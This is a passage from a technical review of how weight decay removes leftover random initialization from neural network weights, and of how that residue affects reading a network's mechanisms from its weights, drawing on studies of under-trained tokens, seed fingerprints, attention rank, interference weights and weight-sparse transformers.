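Such unused rows exist because developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. Land and Bartolo give the example of " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that is severely under-trained in GPT-J, a later model that reused the vocabulary. Tokens like this can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

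A model looks up a token's input embedding row only when the token appears in the text, so the row of a token that never appears has a gradient of exactly zero. Each weight in that row then follows the exponential law, even under AdamW. A row of 4,096 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 starts with a length of about 1.28, and a retention factor of 1% would reduce it to about 0.013.

Land and Bartolo's observations fit this. The input rows of untrained tokens have lengths near zero in OLMo v1.7, but not in the first OLMo, which was trained without decay on the embeddings. The rows also stay away from zero in Pythia and in GPT-NeoX-20B, a related model, although both were trained with weight decay. The software used to train them applies decay only to weights that the network uses in the current step, so it never shrinks the row of a token that never occurs. The correct retention factor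 for these rows is therefore 100%, rather than the value calculated from the published decay strength.

The two OLMo versions may differ in more than how they treat embeddings, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But these rows certainly have zero gradient, which makes them the clearest case of leftover initialization in trained language models.

Land and Bartolo used model weights to look for under-trained tokens without access to the training data. In OLMo v1.7, short input rows were a good sign that a token was under-trained. Land and Bartolo prompted the model with all 49,575 tokens that they could test and confirmed 191 as faulty. Of these, 175 were among the 993 tokens they had ranked as most suspicious based on the weights. In the first OLMo, the length of the input rows wasn't enough, and they had to use the output weights instead. Weight decay therefore made under-trained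 tokens easier to identify from the input rows in OLMo v1.7. But short rows also predicted under-trained tokens well in Pythia and GPT-NeoX, where the residue of the initialization was intact, because residue obscures little when the starting values are small compared with the learned ones.

Removing the residue of initialization doesn't repair faulty tokens. Weight decay had already brought the rows of some of the 191 faulty tokens in OLMo v1.7 close to zero. They were still faulty because the model had never learned what they meant, and decay can't supply that information.

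Rare tokens have weakly driven weights, and decay can shrink what the model has learned about them. With common settings for Adam's running averages (0.9 for the gradient and 0.95 for its square), a single isolated gradient moves a weight by about 6η in total. If a token occurs once every N steps and always pushes a weight in the same direction, learning and decay balance at about

6/(λN)

For λ = 0.1, this is 0.06 for a token that occurs once every 1,000 steps and 0.006 for one that occurs once every 10,000 steps. The second value is well below a typical starting value of 0.02. Real gradients don't always point the same way, so the weights could be smaller still. This may partly explain why Land and Bartolo found that their measures followed a token's frequency over the whole range, not just for tokens that were almost absent.

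The same test doesn't work on output embeddings, which turn the model's final hidden vector h into a score for each token. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on token i's output row is

(p_i − y_i)h

where p_i is the probability that the model gives the token, and y_i is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, y_i is always 0, so the gradient is p_i h. This is small but not zero, and each step pushes the row away from h. As a result, the output rows of unused tokens all move in a similar direction, which Land and Bartolo use to identify them. Some models use one matrix for both input and output, and there the input rows receive this push too.

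The difference between two unused output rows may still be mostly residue of the initialization. Any updates the two rows share cancel when we subtract one row from the other, as with the weights on two equally bright corner pixels in MNIST.

Unused tokens make up little of a model. Land and Bartolo found that typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. Nobody has a comparable list of inputs that never occur in the hidden layers, so we can't infer from the embeddings how many directions in the rest of the network receive no gradient.

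### Recognizing a model's random seed

Another approach is to look for traces of the initialization in a trained model's outputs. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to recognize a model's random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. They gave 10,000 sequences of random tokens to 12-layer language models and recorded the predictions.

An untrained model predicts some tokens far more often than others, and which tokens these are depends on the seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* found that one token was the top prediction for 10.2% of random sequences in an untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters. If all tokens were equally likely to be the top prediction, the figure would be about 0.002%.

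The preference arises because functions such as the ReLU remove negative values, which gives the outputs for unrelated inputs something in common. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale where 0 means that two vectors are at right angles and 1 that they point the same way. In a simplified network, *Transformers Are Born Biased* calculates that the similarity between unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 1/π, or 0.32, after one ReLU layer and to 0.49 after a second. If the second layer instead averages over T tokens, as attention roughly does in an untrained network, the similarity becomes

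T/(T + π − 1)

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Averaging cancels what differs between the tokens and keeps what they share. The final vectors then all point in nearly the same direction, and the model favours whichever tokens have output rows close to it.

Training on about 10 billion tokens removes almost all of this preference. Tong and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured a given token on each random input, before and after training, and the rank correlation between the two settled at about 0.006. With 10,000 inputs, a single token often shows a correlation of that size by chance, so they had to pool many tokens to detect the signal. They could then link each of four trained models to its own initialization. They found no link between a trained model and another model's initialization, although all four had seen the same text in the same order.

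Tong and colleagues also recognized models derived from Llama 2 7B, in one case after 500 billion tokens of further training. These models started from trained weights, so the result shows that traces of those weights survived further training, but it provides no evidence about random starting values.

The link to the seed may come from parts of the initial weights that training left unchanged. Random sequences can activate directions that ordinary text never uses, and the initial weights survive in those directions unless weight decay removes them. They could therefore affect the model's response to random input even if they have no effect on its outputs for the training data. Optimizer noise is an unlikely explanation, because fresh noise is uncorrelated with the initial weights.

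The signal could also arise because training builds on the roles that hidden dimensions happen to have at the start. The trained model would then resemble its initialization even if no residue of the starting weights remained. Testing models trained with several decay strengths could help separate the two explanations, since residue should fade with the retention factor, while resemblance due to inherited roles need not. Tong and colleagues report that the correlation levels off above chance during training. This is expected if roles are inherited, but residue would also level off in a run without decay, and they don't give their decay strength.

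Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, likewise found that models trained on exactly the same data can produce distinguishable text, even when their training differs only in the random seed. But a seed can set the order of the examples as well as the initial weights, so the result doesn't by itself show that the initial weights cause the difference, or that traces of them remain after training.

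*Transformers Are Born Biased* also describes a possible lasting effect of initialization that doesn't depend on the seed. In an untrained model, attention at each position roughly averages the tokens up to that point. The first position has nothing to average, so its output varies more than the others. Many trained models give excessive attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The paper tests corrections that rescale attention outputs to even out the variation. With one of them, a small model developed almost no attention sinks and predicted text about as well as it did without the correction. But the correction stayed in place throughout training, so the cause could be the architecture rather than the initial state. In either case, the effect involves learned weights and isn't a remnant of the initial ones.

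### Comparing the weights themselves

Tong and colleagues also compared weights directly as a baseline for their own method. They joined all of a model's parameters into one vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after training. It was 0.58 for all four seeds. Taken at face value, this means 0.58², or 34%, of the trained model's squared norm lies along the direction of its initial weights.

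Parameters that were never random probably inflate this figure. A normalization gain that starts at 1 adds as much to the squared norm as 2,500 weights of size 0.02, and the gains start the same in every model. This would help explain why trained models from different seeds still had a similarity of 0.30 to 0.33, even though their random weights were unrelated at the start.

The gap between 0.58 and these values suggests that the trained models keep a good deal of their own random initialization. But the models from different seeds had also trained on different text by the time of the comparison, which could account for some of the gap. Initialization residue is also only part of what a model keeps. Weights that the gradient moved only slightly also resemble their starting values, as do the many weights that never changed sign in Sakai and Ichikawa's experiment. A better test would leave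 out the gains, compare each matrix separately and check whether the similarity falls as the retention factor falls.

When nobody has saved the initial weights, one can still examine a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs along different directions. For a large square matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, random-matrix theory predicts that they spread from 0 to about

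2σ√n

where n is the number of rows. With n = 4,096 and σ = 0.02, the upper limit is 2.56. Singular values far above the limit are a sign of learned structure. It is tempting to regard the remaining bulk, which may look just like that of a random matrix, as what is left of the initialization.

But fresh noise can produce the same shape. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, AdamW reaches a noise level of 0.039, which would put the upper limit of the bulk at 5.0. Residue with a retention factor of 5% would reach only 0.13, so a random-looking bulk that extends to 5.0 can't consist only of shrunken initial values. It is less safe to conclude that little of the initialization is left because a matrix looks quite different from it, since such a matrix can still contain almost all of its initialization, as in Ding's small model.

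## Tests that vary weight decay and measure how readable the weights are

Trained networks keep anywhere from almost none to most of their initialization residue. One could test whether this affects readability by training the same network at several decay strengths and comparing how well people can tell from the weights what each version computes. Several studies have done part of this test.

### Reading a bilinear layer

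In a ReLU layer, the input determines which neurons are active, so the weights alone don't give a simple formula for the output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this problem with a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear functions of its input:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Neuron a therefore outputs (w_a · x)(v_a · x), where w_a and v_a are its rows in W and V.

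Suppose we want to know what raises the score for the digit 5. That score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with weights u_a, so it equals

xᵀQx, where Q = Σ u_a w_a v_aᵀ

Each entry of Q gives the effect of one pair of inputs. The order of the two inputs doesn't matter, so we can average Q with its transpose, which makes it symmetric. A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors e_i at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues μ_i, and the score becomes

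xᵀQx = Σ μ_i (e_i · x)²

Each term takes the dot product of the input with one pattern, squares it and multiplies the result by an eigenvalue. For example, a neuron that outputs x₁x₂ has the patterns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalues ½ and −½, because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The calculation is exact and requires no data.

Pearce and colleagues applied this to small MNIST classifiers and plotted the eigenvectors as images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The two most important positive patterns for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke in different positions. In another test, they trained a network to detect whether an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The leading eigenvector, computed from the weights alone, showed the target image.

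Without regularization, some eigenvectors put a lot of weight on isolated pixels near the edge. Pearce and colleagues compared two remedies, weight decay and random noise added to the training images. They measured the results with

(Σ|z_i|)² / Σ z_i²

which equals k for a list with k equal entries and zeros elsewhere. Applied to the eigenvalues, it roughly counts the important eigenvectors. Applied to an eigenvector, it roughly counts the pixels that matter.

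Input noise made the top five eigenvectors much sparser, but weight decay did not. Decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors, while noise increased it. (The paper's main text claims that noise lowers the rank, but the appendix it cites reports the opposite.) Decay therefore left fewer patterns to examine but did not make the most important ones cleaner.

The decay may not have removed the residue, so this doesn't show that residue is harmless. The standard settings were AdamW with a decay strength of 1, a peak learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 2,048 images. Training lasted 20 to 100 passes through the data, or about 600 to 3,000 steps. If the cosine schedule ended at zero, the retention factor was about 74% for the shortest runs and 22% for the longest.

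Input noise may have removed some residue itself. A pixel that is black in every image no longer stays at zero once noise is added, so its weights receive a gradient. In a linear model with squared error, noise of variance s² on each pixel changes the average loss for an example to

(w · x − y)² + s²‖w‖²

The second term is an L2 penalty, so the cleaner patterns could come partly from removing residue from the random initialization, although Pearce and colleagues attribute them to reduced overfitting.

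They also used the weights of an unregularized network to construct images that, when added to a digit, made the network misclassify it. These images changed only pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of the training examples. The attack shows that the weights on those pixels can affect the output, but it doesn't show whether the network learned them, because a leftover random weight on an always-black pixel would also affect the output if an attacker lit that pixel.

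### Recovering training images from weights

Haim and colleagues showed in 2022 that some of a classifier's training images can be recovered from its weights. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method and tested how weight decay affects it.

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and Φ(θ; x) its output. With an L2 penalty, training minimizes Σ ℓ_i + ½λ‖θ‖², where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. Where the gradient is zero,

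θ = Σ c_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i), with c_i = −(1/λ) × ∂ℓ_i/∂Φ

This is the earlier stationary-point formula for all layers at once, and it relates the weights to the training images x_i. An attacker who knows θ can start with random images and coefficients and adjust them until the right side of the formula matches the left. If the match is good enough, some of the random images turn into training images.

A similar equation holds without weight decay for many ReLU classifiers trained with cross-entropy, but only for the direction of θ and only in the limit of infinite training. Its coefficients are zero except for the images closest to the decision boundary.

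Leftover initialization violates both equations. First-layer gradients lie in the span of the training images, so the right side can't include the leftover initialization. These experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each. After training on 100 of them, the gradient is zero in at least 2,972 directions, which contain about 97% of the squared norm of the initial first-layer weights. The attacker's images can only match this part of the weights by becoming more like random noise.

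The results fit this account. With standard initialization and no decay, the attack recovered no training images. Haim and colleagues had succeeded only when the first layer's weights started at a scale of about 0.0001, some 200 times smaller than usual for a layer of this size. Buzaglo and colleagues found that adding an L2 penalty made the attack work with standard initialization. At some penalty strengths, the attack recovered many more images than it did with the small first layer. With the penalty, it also worked on convolutional networks, where the earlier method had failed.

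One of these convolutional networks trained for a million steps with λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01. If the learning rate was constant, the retention factor was e^(−10), or about 0.005%.

Buzaglo and colleagues explain the failures differently, arguing that training without decay approaches the limiting equation too slowly and that a small initialization speeds this up. But the two explanations overlap in the first layer. Without decay, the residue there never shrinks, so the equation can become accurate only as the learned weights grow large relative to the residue.

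The small first layer and the L2 penalty are quite different changes, but both leave little residue. Together they are good evidence that residue can interfere with this way of reading weights. Decay also left more images close to the decision boundary, where they are easier to recover, so residue doesn't explain the whole effect.

The attack can recover a training photograph of a truck, but this doesn't explain how the network tells trucks from animals. In Haim and colleagues' networks, some training images were visible in the first-layer weights when those weights were plotted as pictures. These weights memorize training data, and weight decay can make such weights easier to read without removing them. Most of the networks were trained on only a few hundred images. With 5,000 training images, the attack recovered only a few dozen well.

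### Why decay lowers the rank of attention matrices

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, or roughly the number of independent directions it uses. A low-rank matrix should be easier to read because it has fewer parts. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) explain why weight decay lowers the rank of attention layers.

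An attention head uses a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K to set how much one token draws on another. Only their product W_KᵀW_Q affects the result, but weight decay acts on each matrix separately. The same is true of the value and projection matrices, which determine what information the head passes on.

Suppose a and b are single numbers instead of matrices, and the network uses their product w = ab. For a given w, the penalty ½λ(a² + b²) is smallest when a and b both have size √|w|, and it then equals λ|w|. This penalty pulls w toward zero with the same force λ however small w is, whereas the pull of an ordinary penalty, ½λw², weakens as w shrinks. If the data support w only weakly, w therefore goes all the way to zero.

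For two matrices A and B, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) for a given product ABᵀ is the sum of the product's singular values, so the same constant pull acts on each singular value. Kobayashi and colleagues worked out the final result for a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. A singular value s in the relation between inputs and targets ends up at s − λ, or at zero if s is below λ. In a single matrix it would end up at s/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.4, this gives:

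| Singular value in the data | Product of two matrices | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

Weight decay on a single matrix shrinks every value, but not to zero. When two matrices are multiplied together, decay on both removes the weakest parts of what the network would otherwise learn.

The argument requires A and B to be balanced, which means that AᵀA = BᵀB. Random starting matrices aren't exactly balanced. For gradient descent with very small steps, the loss gradient cancels out of the difference, leaving

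d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB)

The imbalance is therefore another trace of initialization. It stays fixed without decay, and with decay it shrinks as the square of the retention factor. AdamW doesn't follow this equation exactly, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the imbalance in a small transformer still disappeared faster when decay was stronger.

They also found that corresponding rows of the query and key matrices have nearly equal norms in Llama 2 7B, as balance requires. This is only weak evidence that decay had an effect, because rows of 4,096 random weights drawn at the same scale start with nearly equal norms, and small-step gradient descent without decay would keep the difference between their squared norms constant.

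Kobayashi and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter language model on 10 billion tokens and varied weight decay only in the attention layers. They measured the pseudo-rank of the query-key and value-output matrix products, which is the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger decay clearly lowered it for both products, and did the same in a vision transformer.

Removing residue could also lower the pseudo-rank. Suppose an attention head has 64 nonzero singular values. Five are learned and equal 10, and the other 59 are residue and equal 0.5. Reaching 95% of the sum takes 57 of the 64 values. If the residue in each of the two matrices shrinks to a fifth of its size, the 59 small values in the product fall to 0.02, and five values are enough to reach 95%. The pseudo-rank drops from 89% to 8%, although the learned part hasn't changed.

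### Attention in larger language models

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, repeated the rank measurements in larger models. They mainly studied how well pretrained models learn new tasks, and found that stronger decay than the usual 0.1 helped. They trained one set of models, with the OLMo-2-1B architecture and about 1.5 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens with eleven decay strengths from 0 to 1.

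Stronger decay again lowered the rank. At the usual strength of 0.1, the query-key and value-projection products were both still close to full rank, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had seen a noticeable reduction. At a strength of 1, the rank of the query-key product had roughly halved, while the value-projection product was still close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models that Han and colleagues trained, the value-projection rank barely changed up to a strength of 1, but at higher strengths it collapsed and performance dropped sharply.

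The published settings are enough to estimate how much residue the OLMo models kept. Batches of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens give about 14,300 steps. With a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a cosine schedule, the retention factors are:

| Decay strength | Residue left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 4% |

The residue therefore shrinks over the same range in which the query-key rank falls. But little residue is left at a strength of 1, so it can't be why the value-projection product keeps its high rank there. Han and colleagues also examined the published OLMo-2-1B model, which trained on more than 100 times as much text. At similar settings almost no residue would remain, yet the model's attention products are nearly full rank, so that rank must come from learned weights or optimizer noise.

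Lower rank isn't always good for the model either. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment, predictions were best with a decay of about 0.1 on attention, and stronger decay made them slightly worse. With a decay of 0.1 on the other layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

### Evidence from activations

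Most interpretability research examines activations, the values that neurons and layers produce when the network processes data. Weight decay also affects how readable activations are, but activations can't reveal traces of the random initialization along input directions absent from the data.

Han and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, to predict whether a film review was positive and what a news article was about. The probes were generally more accurate on models pretrained with stronger weight decay, at every layer and in all five groups of models.

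In the group trained on 210 billion tokens, raising the decay strength from 0.1 to 1 increased the loss on new text from 2.61 to 2.71, but the probes still tended to do better. Better language modelling therefore doesn't fully explain the probes' improvement. The information had become easier to read with a linear classifier, but individual neurons or weights didn't necessarily have a clearer meaning, because a probe can combine thousands of activations.

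A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for individual features by learning to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (2026) trained 64 small vision transformers on images of traffic signs with different training settings. Weight decay affected the behaviour of the sparse autoencoders more than any other setting did.

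Another comparison, of otherwise matched models trained with different weight decay, showed a sharp threshold near 0.01. The autoencoder used the same few features over and over when decay was below the threshold, and more diverse features when it was above.

This is the clearest evidence here that decay affects individual features, but they are the autoencoder's features, which describe the transformer's activations. Nobody read the transformer's mechanism from its weights. The threshold doesn't establish that residue is the cause either. The retention factor can also seem to drop suddenly when decay strength increases tenfold at each step. A retention factor of 90% at one strength falls to about 35% at ten times that strength and 0.003% at a hundred times.

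Researchers can also apply weight decay to the autoencoder instead of the network under study. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that an L2 penalty on the autoencoder's weights made its features more consistent across random seeds on MNIST.

### Lower rank and cleaner features

The studies measured different things, so they don't add up to a general effect of decay on readability:

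| Study | Evidence from | What stronger decay did |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | weights | fewer important eigenvectors, but the top ones no sparser |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | weights | more recoverable training images, at some strengths |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | weights | lower rank in both attention products |
| Han and colleagues | weights | lower rank, mainly in the query-key product |
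| Han and colleagues | activations | more accurate linear probes |
| *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* | activations | more diverse autoencoder features above about 0.01 |

Theory and controlled experiments on image classifiers and language models provide good evidence that weight decay lowers rank, although the size of the effect varies widely. Lower rank leaves fewer parts to examine, but each part may still mix several unrelated functions. Pearce and colleagues warn that even in a low-rank layer, an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

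There is much less evidence that decay makes individual features in the weights cleaner. The one study in the table that measured this found almost no effect, but it probably applied decay too briefly to remove the residue. The grokking experiments found cleaner weights with decay than with dropout, but the two groups of networks had also learned differently.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied weight decay alone and scored how well mechanisms can be read from the weights. Such an experiment would need networks with the same initial weights, training examples, example order and learning rates. The decay strengths should be chosen by how much of the initial weights would remain after training. For example, over 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001, strengths of 0, 0.007, 0.046 and 0.092 would leave 100%, 50%, 1% and 0.01%.

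The task should have a known answer and many input directions with no gradient. Modular addition has a known answer but not many such directions. Pearce and colleagues' target-image task would suit better, because its answer is a particular picture and MNIST has many blank pixels, which give no gradient. Training on only 300 images would make the test harder, since at least 484 of the 784 input directions would then have no gradient.

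Researchers could score how closely the leading eigenvector matches the target image, how many eigenvectors they need to reproduce the network's answers, and how often people who don't know the decay strength can identify the rule. These scores might not all improve together. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained vision transformers with different strengths of a loss that encourages related neurons to be close together. As the title indicates, the circuits became more concentrated, but individual neurons did not become more specialized.

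Decay also changes what a network learns, so a second test should isolate the effect of the residue. Researchers could take the network trained without decay and remove the part of each first-layer weight vector that is at right angles to every training input, which would leave the network's outputs on the training images unchanged. They could also add the removed part to a network trained with strong decay. Both steps would isolate the residue best in networks trained with plain gradient descent, because Adam can also change the weights in these directions.

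If removing the residue made the undecayed network as readable as the decayed one, residue would be the main reason for the difference. If removing it didn't improve readability, the benefit of decay would have to come from how it changes the learned weights. The result could also depend on the initial scale, so the experiment should include both ordinary and large starting weights.

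## Other causes of unreadable weights, and other ways to remove the residue

A network with no trace of its random start could still be hard to read, because learned weights can look as arbitrary as residue. One reason is superposition, which persists however long weight decay has acted. Methods other than weight decay can also remove residue. Some force weights to exactly zero during training, and others clean up the weights afterwards.

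### Superposition and interference weights

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for example whether a text is in French. A layer with 1,000 neurons can represent more than 1,000 features by giving each one a direction in the space of neuron outputs instead of a neuron of its own. That many directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so some features overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features are rarely active together.

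The smallest example fits three features into two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. If a matrix W compresses the features and its transpose Wᵀ unpacks them, the overall weights are U = WᵀW. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −½ to each of the others. The network only needs to copy the features, so the −½ weights are useless, but they do little harm. When one feature is active, a ReLU turns the −½ at the other two outputs into zero. Errors appear only when two features are active at once, and each then comes out as ½ instead of 1.

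*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such unwanted connections interference weights. Its first toy model had 100 features, each active 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. Suppose such a network represents all 100 features equally well, with useful weights of 1. U has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to 100, so their squares add up to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The squares of all the weights in U have the same sum. The useful weights account for 100 of it, which leaves at least 400 for the 9,900 interference weights, so their typical size is at least 0.2.

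Olah and colleagues also trained a second network with a different random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Interference weights can therefore look random and depend on the seed without being initialization residue.

Weight decay doesn't specifically target interference weights. In this model, ‖W‖² equals the sum of the diagonal entries of U, which are the useful weights, so the L2 penalty doesn't include the interference weights. Decoupled decay multiplies W by a constant, which shrinks every entry of U by the same fraction and leaves interference as large as before relative to the useful weights. Decay might still reduce interference by making the network give up its least useful features, but the network would then be able to do less.

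In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections between them, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not have separated the two. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as very preliminary.

### Interference in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team then looked for interference in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The team multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

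One of them connects the token "IN" to the token "utions". It is the largest weight from "IN" to any output score, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, this weight raises the score of a nonsensical ending, but other paths through the network outweigh it. Such a weight can survive training because the gradient on it is small once other paths have brought the probability of "utions" close to zero.

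The team scored each virtual weight by its effectiveness, which is how much the output probabilities change without it, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from a starting value of 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more, so size is a poor guide to which of these weights matter. Decay doesn't depend on their usefulness either.

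Filtering out interference would still leave many weights to read. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The team estimates that keeping 2.43% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model.

Some useful weights are also misleading when read on their own. One feature in the model responds to line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, almost exactly cancels the effect of position. The direct weight from the line-break token is small, and the feature singles out line breaks mainly because other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights. Removing the residue wouldn't make this mechanism easier to see in a list of the largest weights.

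The Transformer Circuits Thread experiment doesn't test whether weight decay reduces interference, because the team trained the model using Adam without weight decay. The experiment defines interference as any virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful, which would include connections that come from leftover initial values. Directions that receive exactly zero gradient are probably rare in this model, since thousands of tokens and positions pass through a space of only 256 dimensions. But training stopped after 11,933 steps, while the loss was still falling, so some virtual weights may partly reflect the random initialization.

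### Noise without known structure

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found unexplained noise in much simpler networks. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out how one network did this, confirmed the explanation in the others, and tried to use it to write short proofs of the networks' accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the true accuracy, 99.92% on average. A shorter proof that used part of the explanation guaranteed about 95%, and even shorter proofs that used more of it guaranteed 70% or less.

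The networks pay more attention to larger numbers. This behaviour comes from a product of four matrices, whose largest singular value is around 7,800 and whose second is about 13. The product is therefore very close to rank one, but its factors are less so. When Gross and colleagues replaced each factor with a rank-one approximation, they had to allow for the leftover parts combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

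Worst-case errors build up when numbers are multiplied. If each of four numbers may be 10% too large, their product may be 46% too large, because 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without knowing how the errors are related.

Gross and colleagues call the leftover parts structureless noise and don't trace them to the initialization in the main text. They mention randomly initialized networks there only when citing other work on how errors can fail to build up from layer to layer. Residue like that on blank pixels is unlikely here, because the vectors for 64 numbers probably span all of the network's 32 dimensions. It is more plausible that some weights changed little in training, since attention depends almost entirely on one direction and the others may receive little gradient. Comparing the leftover parts with the saved initial weights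 would show whether they were there from the start.

### Forcing weights to exactly zero

The most direct way to make weights simpler is to allow fewer nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every AdamW step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ended up nonzero.

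They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many neurons and other units as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code about equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person might be able to trace the circuit without data from the task. Another circuit counts open brackets by averaging over the text. Gao and colleagues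 therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the count and cause errors. The model did make these errors, as did dense models of similar ability.

The method's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The Transformer Circuits Thread article also reports that Drori repeated the experiment and found small, interpretable circuits that could misrepresent how the model computes its answers.

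Forced zeros also remove residue more completely than decay does. Decoupled decay shrinks a weight that has no gradient but never quite brings it to zero. With forced zeros, such a weight becomes zero as soon as it is no longer among the largest entries, and it stays zero. Only one in 1,000 normally distributed random numbers lies more than 3.3 standard deviations from zero, so a modest number of larger learned weights is enough to displace almost all the residue.

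There may be one exception. Gao and colleagues left each neuron at least four nonzero weights to keep it from dying, and they suspect this keeps some useless neurons alive. The weights left in such a neuron could be shrunken versions of their initial values.

The two methods can also lead to different solutions. The neuron described earlier has two inputs that are always equal, and its weights of 0.5 and −0.3 add up to the correct total of 0.2. Weak decay brings both weights close to 0.1. A rule that allows only one nonzero weight would set the second to zero and keep the first, which would then settle at 0.2. The result is simpler to read, but the random initialization may have determined which of the two inputs the neuron uses.

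Forced zeros change what a network learns, because each neuron can use only a few inputs, so the smaller circuits aren't evidence that residue made the dense models hard to read. Gao and colleagues also used a decay strength of 0.1 in the sparse models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of forced zeros.

### Explaining individual weights

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether single weights in such models have a recognizable role. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*".

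To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text. They repeated the test on ten new samples and counted only the weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Type | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
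|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | dense | 0.4% |

The abstract's range for sparse models, 12 to 31%, is higher than these stricter rates. Drori's two models have the same architecture and were trained on the same kind of text, so they make the fairest comparison. A rule shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rules were also limited to describing nearby tokens, so the test would miss a weight that responds to the meaning of a passage.

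Testing weights by removing them one at a time can exaggerate the importance of residue. Removing the first weight from the neuron with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 changes its total from 0.2 to −0.3. After weak decay has brought both weights to 0.1, removing either one changes the total only from 0.2 to 0.1. The neuron computes the same thing on the training data before and after decay, yet the first weight appears five times as important before decay.

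### Subtracting the initial weights

Anyone who has saved the initial weights W_0 can try to remove the residue from the final weights W_T after training:

W_clean = W_T − R × W_0

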